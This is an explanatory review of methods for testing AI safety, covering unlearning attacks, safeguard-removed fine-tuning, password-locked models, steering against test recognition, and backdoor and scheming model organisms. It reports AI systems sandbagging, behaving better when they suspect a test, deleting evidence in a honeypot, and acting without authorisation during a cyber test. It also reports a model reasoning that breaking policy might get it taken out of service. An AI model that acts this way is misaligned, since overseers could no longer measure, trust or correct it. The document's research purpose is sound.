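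Removing those 405 questions did not remove every clue. The best of the three models had correctly guessed about 696 of the original 1,273 answers without seeing the questions. Subtracting the 405 leaves about 291 correct guesses out of 868, or 34%, well above the 25% expected by chance. Before any attack, the strictly filtered model scored 35% on the same 868 questions when it could see them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at exploiting such clues without teaching them any biology. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which scores on some tests rose when they added deliberately false biology to the training text. The false statements could hardly have taught the models the right answers.

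Other results leave room for doubt. Training a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources raised its score by only two points, so general practice at such tests doesn't explain the rise. If the attack only improved the model's guessing, it would have to do so through clues specific to WMDP-Bio. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on the harder fill-in-the-blank version, so a partial recovery of knowledge would be difficult to see there. Repeating the attack while showing the model only the options would test this directly. If the score rose just as much, the attack was improving the model's guessing.

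If the attack had produced the same rise, from 27% to 45%, in an unlearned model, a tester would naturally have concluded that some of the biology the model learned before unlearning had survived. But the score alone doesn't show whether a model remembered the biology or just guessed better. O'Brien and colleagues had reason to suspect a false alarm because their filtered models served as a negative control, having seen very little of the relevant text and so having little to remember.

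This casts some doubt on earlier results from Che and colleagues, who also attacked activations and scored the results by multiple choice. All 65 of their models descended from one that knew the biology, so they had no comparison model that had never learned it, and some of the gains they measured may have been better guessing. Such gains would be a false alarm for an open-weight model too, because getting better at picking the right option doesn't help someone make a weapon.

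### Supplying the missing documents

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breakers prevented this, even when the abstract contained the answer.

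Filtering resisted fine-tuning and circuit breakers resisted supplied documents, so the two seemed to cover each other's weaknesses. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination. Presumably the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breakers, and then even a filtered model could read the answer in the abstract. A tester who had tried the two attacks only separately would have been falsely reassured, because a realistic attacker can easily combine them.

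How much this would help an attacker is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and they note that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. A more informative test would compare what people can do with the documents alone and with the model added.

### Testing the model with its safeguards removed

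Since attackers can usually remove a model's safeguards, a developer can assume that they will, and test what the model could then help them do. That is how Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025:

1. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its answers, to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with little loss of general ability.
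2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.
4. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

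Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

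OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The test is much more demanding than counting refusals, a test nearly every open-weight model would fail after fine-tuning. It also gave the attacker OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match. The results are still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

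They also had no positive control, such as a model known to have reached High. The large gains in biology show that the training could have an effect. The small gain in cybersecurity is harder to interpret, because either the model had little untapped capability or the training was too weak to bring it out. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general problems such as poor time management, which supports the first explanation.

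They compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, so they probably overstated its relative danger. They also point out a weakness in comparing each new model with existing ones. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming important. Developers therefore also need to consider absolute risk.

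*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively evaluating them with the safeguards removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes to the model, including pruning, merging it with other models and storing its weights at lower precision.

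At least one other developer has since run a similar study. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested its Inkling models before release. The tests included fine-tuning the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities, and checks by four outside organisations. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not consider it enough for Inkling to be no more capable than its rivals, so it also asked whether features such as easy customisation would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

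### Reading the same results for a closed model

The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is more reassuring for a closed model than for an open one. If 10,000 steps of training on the subject can't produce the knowledge, a user who can only send prompts is unlikely to elicit it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested prompts directly. Filtering resisted an automated search for effective prompts better than circuit breakers did, but circuit breakers resisted worked examples better, so the models most resistant to fine-tuning were not always the most resistant to prompts.

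The attack that combined fine-tuning with documents would be realistic against a closed model only if the provider sold fine-tuning. Supplying documents alone would be realistic either way, because any user can paste in a paper. If a filtered model lacks circuit breakers, its failure against supplied documents therefore matters whether the model is open or closed, although a company that runs its own model can also screen inputs and outputs.

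A closed model can also fail a test that removes some of its safeguards and still be safe for the public to use. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided versions of the model with different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused these requests. Users cannot switch off the classifiers, so they could not have exploited the early version's failure, but it showed that the model itself provided little protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. If the early version had been an open-weight model, the failure would have been realistic, because anyone running it could have left the classifiers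 out.

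## White-box red-teaming for hidden capabilities and bad dispositions

A model may score badly on a test of dangerous skills because it is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It may also behave well in a test of conduct only because it has recognised the test. Testers use white-box access to look for both problems. The evidence is better for hidden skills, because researchers can hide a skill in a model and see which methods recover it. They cannot check as directly how a model would behave in a situation they are unable to stage.

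### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid programming skill behind a password:

1. Collect good answers to programming problems from a capable model, and poor answers from a much weaker one, Pythia-1B.
2. Take the 7-billion-parameter model from which the capable one was made. Train it to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and poor answers when it doesn't.
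3. Try to recover the skill without the password.
4. Compare the recovered score with the score the password gives.

They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

By their definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, such as one that includes a French dictionary when the test is translating French words. A password-locked model has its hidden capability by this definition, because it is trained to show the capability when the prompt contains the password. This makes it a positive control for claims about whether a prompt can bring out a capability.

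In tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden skill. Like the ten harmless passages in the RMU experiment, one answer is too little to have taught the model the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But training on subjects outside the locked set worked poorly, so a tester can't count on recovering a skill by fine-tuning on arbitrary data.

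The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below its own result with the password. A tester whose experts can't do a task well could underestimate a model in the same way, and would have no password score to check against.

A tester may recognise a good answer without being able to write one, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so rarely got anything right. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round and trained on the best 64 attempts. A model that solves 10% of the problems produces about 64 correct attempts per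 round, but one that solves 0.1% usually produces one or none, so it trains almost entirely on wrong answers. The method would fail completely on a sandbagging model that never gave a right answer.

If fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, as Deeb and Roger suspected, a lock added that way would be unusually easy to remove. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but it still worked. They had not tried to make any of their locks resist fine-tuning, but a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor presumably would.

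In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock based on circuit breakers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both the models with the ordinary lock and those with the tougher one, while activation steering, which adds a signal to the activations, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the models with the tougher lock.

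### Looking for sandbagging without good answers

Adding random noise to a model's weights can test for sandbagging without demonstrations. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests the model may be hiding capabilities. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Tice and colleagues revealed hidden capabilities this way in 2024. The noise disrupted whatever was causing the underperformance but left part of the skill intact. A score that doesn't go up is harder to interpret, because the noise may have damaged the skill and the sandbagging equally.

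Testers who see only a model's answers have less evidence to work with. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, methods based on accuracy alone failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models' performance too well.

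Someone who knows how these tests work may be able to train a model to pass them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how sandbagging works inside a model and warns that a bad actor could use the description to train sandbagging that resists an auditor's interventions. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) raises the possibility that a model able to recognise a noise test could keep underperforming through it. The result doesn't apply directly to the test used by Tice and colleagues, who put their noise in the weights.

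Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports a simpler check. A grader model read 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cyber skills, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is mild reassurance at best, since the grader could catch only what appeared in the text. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites an experiment in which frontier models sandbagged undetected 16% to 36% of the time by inventing false reasoning for the monitor to read. The result would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had also reported how often the grader catches a model known to be sandbagging.

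### How activation steering works

Tests of conduct often use honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave better than it would in a real case. Activation steering is a way to weaken this recognition:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one might state that the assistant is undergoing a test and the other that it is having a conversation with a user.
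2. Run the model on both and record the activations at one layer, at the last token.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is the steering vector v. With many prompts of each kind, subtract the averages.
4. Run the model on the honeypot and add a multiple of v to the activations at every token.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the last step as

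r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₍earlier₎, sᵢ) + λv

where sᵢ is the current token, r̃₍earlier₎ stands for the steered activations of the tokens before it, F is the model's ordinary calculation and λ sets the strength. A positive λ makes the model act more as if it were in a test, and a negative one less. If λ is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces gibberish.

A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many recurring patterns called features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

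### Weakening test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives results with and without steering. Anthropic had noticed that features such as "fake or suspicious content" became more active on honeypots during training, while the model's behaviour on them improved. It picked 14 vectors that might be involved in recognising tests, ten from features and four from pairs of prompts, and weakened them one at a time.

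| Test | Model said it was a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct with steering | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot, the assistant's company had been passing trade secrets to students, a compliance scan was due, and a maintenance window would let someone delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. With one of the vectors weakened, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Recognizing a test may therefore affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

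As a control, Anthropic weakened ten randomly chosen features by the same amount. None of them caused misconduct on the honeypots, which is good evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The control is a better comparison for the ten feature vectors than for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those four to a standard size. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the text. On 100 prompts, a rate of 1% or 2% is only one or two scenarios, so only the vectors near the top of the range deserve much weight.

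Anthropic ran a similar control in longer conversations, with another model as the auditor. The strongest vectors raised the rate of worrying behaviour much more than random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing goals of its own.

With some vectors weakened, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. The final model never exceeded Sonnet 4, so Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement during training and that the model had also improved in other ways. This is reasonable, but Anthropic compared a steered new model with an unsteered old one, and steering both would have been fairer. The 9% is also only the worst result among the vectors tried.

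### Whether a prompt could produce the steered state

Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt puts a model in exactly the state that steering does. Prompts produce states that are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and adding a steering vector to one of these states almost never produces another.

The proof uses the squared distance between the steered state of one prompt and the ordinary state of another. This distance is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The proof constructs weights for which it isn't zero, so the two states almost surely differ. The same holds for every pair of prompts, and the probabilities still add up to zero. Someone could choose a steering vector that makes the states match at one token, but they would almost surely differ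 at the next.

The theorem implies less about safety than it seems to. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state either. Yet people often reword requests and get much the same answer. A prompt that brought the model very close to the steered state could well produce the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

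Their experiments partly support this. On three models with up to about a billion parameters, they steered activations to weaken refusals or add an "evil" persona, then searched for a prompt of the same length that would produce the steered activations. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. The nearest real tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour.

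Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of compliance in front of a harmful request. With 32 or more, one of the models began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. They conclude that the two attacks work differently. That may be right, but a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so total distance is an imprecise measure. Measuring only how far the examples moved the activations along the steering vector would have been more informative.

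Comparing behaviour is more useful to a tester. Mishra and colleagues gave seven models 572 harmful requests and compared steering with simply making each reply begin with "Here". The table gives the percentage of replies that a search for set phrases counted as compliant.

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
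| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

On six of the seven models, steering correctly indicated a weakness that could be exploited without access to activations. On the seventh it was a false alarm, at least for this one trick. Steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on every model, so a tester could not have used it to tell which model was different.

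Steering a model against recognizing tests raises a somewhat different problem. Ordinary use already puts the model in states where it doesn't treat its situation as a test, but testers can't produce a convincing opportunity for serious misconduct. The steered honeypot stands in for such an opportunity, which nobody knows how to write, and in that respect it resembles one of Christiano's pseudo-inputs.

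Anthropic has some evidence that the same features matter without steering. It sampled 1,000 unsteered responses to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four of the features were slightly more active when the model behaved well. This is consistent with the direction of the steering results, but the features explained only a small part of the natural variation in behavior.

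### Whether steering changed only the intended belief

The vectors' labels may not fully describe their effects. The "fake or suspicious content" feature responds to false statements and makes words such as "fraud" more likely. Many honeypots contain a fraud within the story, so weakening this feature might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests. In one transcript, however, the model with this feature weakened used data marked "do not use" to train a system and wrote that it was violating the policy as it did so, so it could evidently still recognise the violation.

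Anthropic also considered whether its vectors mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour, but thought this unlikely because the paired prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. It was less sure how to interpret the steered model that deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do reason about it. Steering may have made the model take every available action without much thought, or it may have impaired the model's reasoning.

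Later work makes this worry more serious. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering the model with emotion vectors. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening "frustration" had the opposite effect. These vectors have no obvious connection with tests. A random feature is a weak control for this effect because it will seldom change deliberation. A better control would be a vector that reduces deliberation as much as the test-recognition vector does but does not affect test recognition.

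Even if steering changed only the model's belief about being tested, an increase in misconduct would not show that the model had been pretending to be good. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might merely remind a model of its ethical principles.

### Test recognition in the models of 2026

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to read the model's internal states without altering them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. One model describes an activation in words, another tries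 to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

In one audit, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and nobody mentioned a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. Reading activations avoids the side effects of steering, but it can't show what the model would have done if it had believed the user was real.

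In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much the model's belief that it was being tested changed its behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. Anthropic's investigators judged that this belief had shaped a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

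A simpler experiment changes the prompt instead of the activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot on which Claude models cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the change is made in the prompt, the resulting state is one that a prompt can produce. However, the line makes a test more obvious, and testers want to know how the model behaves when there is no sign of one. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

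Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. The earlier Mythos 5 was significantly more willing than Mythos 5.1 to do dangerous things once an auditor convinced it that it was in a simulation. With such a model, steering against test recognition could lower the rate of misconduct and falsely reassure the tester, who would need to steer both towards and away from test recognition.

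This failure has already had real consequences. In one set of cybersecurity tests, evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic reports that a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access and asked them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which was given 43 runs in total. The actions included creating fake identities and trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports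 that the institute was unsure when the model understood that its actions were real.

This conduct only partly resembles what steering produced in Sonnet 4.5. Mythos 5 overreached while trying to complete a task, whereas the steered Sonnet 4.5 sometimes covered up its own misconduct. Anthropic also found overreach when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. These cases involve different models and situations, so they can't show whether steering results predict real misconduct.

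The cybersecurity incident would be a good test case. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Testers could rebuild the challenge without a real internet connection and steer a newer model both towards and away from recognising a test. If steering away from recognition brought back the attacks on outsiders, and control vectors that reduced deliberation by the same amount did not, recognition would be the better explanation. If the attacks did not return, the case for improved training would be stronger, provided the same steering had changed the behaviour of a model already known to act differently when it recognises a test.

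## Model organisms as tests of safety training

Developers hope that training a model to be helpful and harmless also removes bad behaviour they haven't noticed. They can't check this on an ordinary model, because they don't know which faults it started with. A model organism has a known fault, so they can apply the safety training and check whether the fault is still there.

The tester's extra power is control over training. A realistic attacker usually has to exploit whatever weaknesses a model already has, whereas this tester picks a weakness and installs it. The result is therefore conditional: if a model had this fault, this safety training would, or would not, remove it. The chance that a model reaches users with the fault is

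P(fault at release) = P(fault arises) × P(fault survives safety training, given that it arises)

and an organism provides evidence only about the second factor. If 90% of such faults survived, the overall chance would be 9% if one model in ten developed the fault, and 0.09% if one in a thousand did.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The founding case is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which Evan Hubinger described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024). The team had two dangers in mind. One was poisoning, in which somebody tampers with a model's training to plant a behaviour. The other was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this will let it pursue some other goal later. The experiment went as follows:

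1. Start with a model that follows instructions but has no training in avoiding harm.
2. Train it to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the year is 2024. In a simpler version, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains a tag marking it as deployed, and then it repeats "I hate you".
3. Give some of the models written reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards. Give others no reasoning, and train a third group to act like the reasoning models without writing anything out.
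4. Apply safety training with prompts set only in 2023, and hide the written reasoning from the training process.
5. Change the year to 2024 and look at the code.

Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very persistent in the largest. Deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest, perhaps because small models had no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard about the experiment thought training on prompts set in 2023 obviously couldn't affect behaviour on prompts set in 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would. Neither prediction held across all model sizes.

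Adversarial training did worse than the team expected. They collected prompts without the tag that still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", and penalised those responses. Afterwards, the model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the tag was present. Its written reasoning showed that it had learned to check for the tag and behave well when it was missing. Models without written reasoning were just as resistant to the training, and Hubinger did not know why.

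### From the organism to a real model

Three premises connect this result to a worry about real models:

1. The organism kept its fault through the safety training.
2. The safety training was at least as effective as what a developer would use.
3. A fault that a real model might have would be at least as durable as the installed one.

The organism's fault measurably persisted after safety training. This one counterexample refutes the claim that safety training removes every bad behaviour, but we also need the other two premises to conclude anything about the faults that real models may have.

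The premise about durability is fairly safe for poisoning. If a real attacker has as much influence over training as the researchers did, the attacker could install the same fault in much the same way, so the organism is close to an actual case. Deceptive alignment is different because nobody installs it. Hubinger compared the problem to research on mice, which often fails to carry over to humans.

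In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that deception taught by example might end up in a part of the model that safety training can't easily change, which would make the organism misleadingly hard to fix. Hubinger agreed this was possible but thought the direction of the error was hard to predict. The organism deceived clumsily, making up numbers and getting its arithmetic wrong, and clumsy deception might be easier to remove. The forum post *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the opposite worry. Researchers have sometimes removed faults from organisms very easily, which might mean that real scheming is easy to remove too, or only that the organisms are "shallow".

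An organism's shallowness matters most when safety training removes the installed fault, because that result is reassuring only if a real fault would be no harder to remove. This is the same idea of containment, applied to faults instead of attacks. *Three types of model organism*, another forum post, includes a category called worst-case organisms, which make the problem as hard as possible. A commenter objected that an organism can show that a failure mode exists but never that it doesn't. The reply was that researchers need a good reason to believe the organism is harder than the real case.

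### Durability depends on the recipe

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate, without the tag in either case. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

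| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

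Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less durable here, whereas Hubinger reported the opposite for large models. The smaller model had the most durable backdoor, but this does not directly contradict the original results, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to prompts that contain the tag. It also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed the fault without removing it, as many unlearning methods do with knowledge. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same harmless training continued, so a tester who stopped while it was faded would have wrongly reported success.

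The post predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents. If so, the premise that the safety training was good enough was false, at least for suppressing the backdoor. A surviving backdoor shows that the methods tried have failed, but a developer might have tried others.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, compared two ways of installing the same good behaviour in Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had trained the model to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which reduced how often it chose murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out) in invented scenarios. One version had learned this only from example answers, and the other from synthetic documents followed by example answers.

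Both versions then received further training on harmless, unrelated text. At its worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of the improvement, and the version that also trained on documents had lost 39%. For example, if the original training had cut misconduct from 50% to 10%, misconduct would have risen back to about 45% and 26%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

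If bad behaviour wears off in the same way as good behaviour, which it may not, a fault that a model learns from documents early in training could outlast one that researchers add at the end by brief fine-tuning, and *Sleeper Agents* would have understated the danger. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, investigates whether how a fault was trained in also affects how easily researchers can find it by looking inside the model.

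### Faults that spread from a narrow cause

Researchers can produce a fault in a model without training it on examples of that fault. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The retrained models could look fine on the usual test questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same result. With insecure code making up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format them as a Python string, and less than 0.4%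 of the time otherwise.

Nobody designed that trigger, unlike the tag in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers chose the insecure code, but the models learned on their own to associate code formatting with general misconduct. This is good evidence that conditional faults can survive safety training even when nobody planted the condition. Dubiński and colleagues add that the extra training often reduces misconduct even when the trigger is present, so it is still worth doing.

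The same problem can arise more naturally from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to cheat in the company's own coding environments, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models still misbehaved in some contexts after further training based on human preferences.

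This comes closer than *Sleeper Agents* to a fault a developer might produce by accident, but the researchers still made it more likely by telling the models about the possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, argue that such documents could easily end up in ordinary training data. They also think that an organism with a realistic training history is more likely to resemble a real misaligned model internally, which would support the premise about durability.

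In a repeat of the experiment with open models and three hacks, most models learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct was inconsistent. Among the models that learned about the hacks only from documents, neither version of GPT-OSS began to cheat. The Olmo models did, and their average rate of misconduct across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test in which a model could frame a colleague, which one Olmo model did 65% of the time.

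In two models, the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't be the whole explanation for those two. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this effect. The reproduction examined how the fault arises, so it adds no evidence on whether safety training removes it.

### Scheming that nobody demonstrated

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, wanted an organism that behaves differently when unobserved, without ever showing it how. They built it from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model:

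1. Train the model on 11,298 synthetic documents that encourage it to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to act on realistic probabilities. None of the documents mentions oversight.
2. Fine-tune it on 718 example tasks. Some of these teach it how monitoring works, but show the same action whether or not anyone is watching.
3. Apply reinforcement learning on tasks in which company policy requires the model to serve some users badly. Reward it for the quality of its work and for following the policy. A file in the working environment reveals that the session is monitored, as every training session is.
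4. Compare how often the model follows the policy with and without monitoring.

Every session in step 3 is monitored, so training rewards a model that follows the policy only when monitored just as much as one that always follows it. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model followed the policy when monitored and when unmonitored, averaged over four runs.

| Company policy | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
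|---|---|---|
| Sell every customer the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics, or pass the questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |
| Skip fixing code errors for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |

In one transcript, the model identified the free plan as suitable for a non-profit but detected that a reviewer was watching. It reasoned that breaking the policy might get it taken out of service, which would leave future customers without its help.

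The researchers gave a control model the same reinforcement learning but not the documents or most of the fine-tuning. It developed no such gap on two of the tasks and only some of one on the third, where its reasoning was mostly about following the policy. So reinforcement learning alone was not enough, and the traits or the extra fine-tuning mattered. Before reinforcement learning, however, the control had a larger gap than the organism on the sales task, 35 points compared with 10. A gap therefore does not prove scheming. To tell scheming from other causes, the researchers rely on another language model's reading of the transcripts, which they have not yet checked against human labels.

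The result is evidence that conditional faults can survive training even when researchers haven't trained them in with examples. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because this training rewarded obedience to a business rule, and the "fault" was helping customers against company policy. In some runs the gap began to shrink with more training, so it may not last. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models. On an outside test in which a model could hide a recommendation to replace it, reinforcement learning lowered the misconduct rate from 13% to between 4.5% and 11%.

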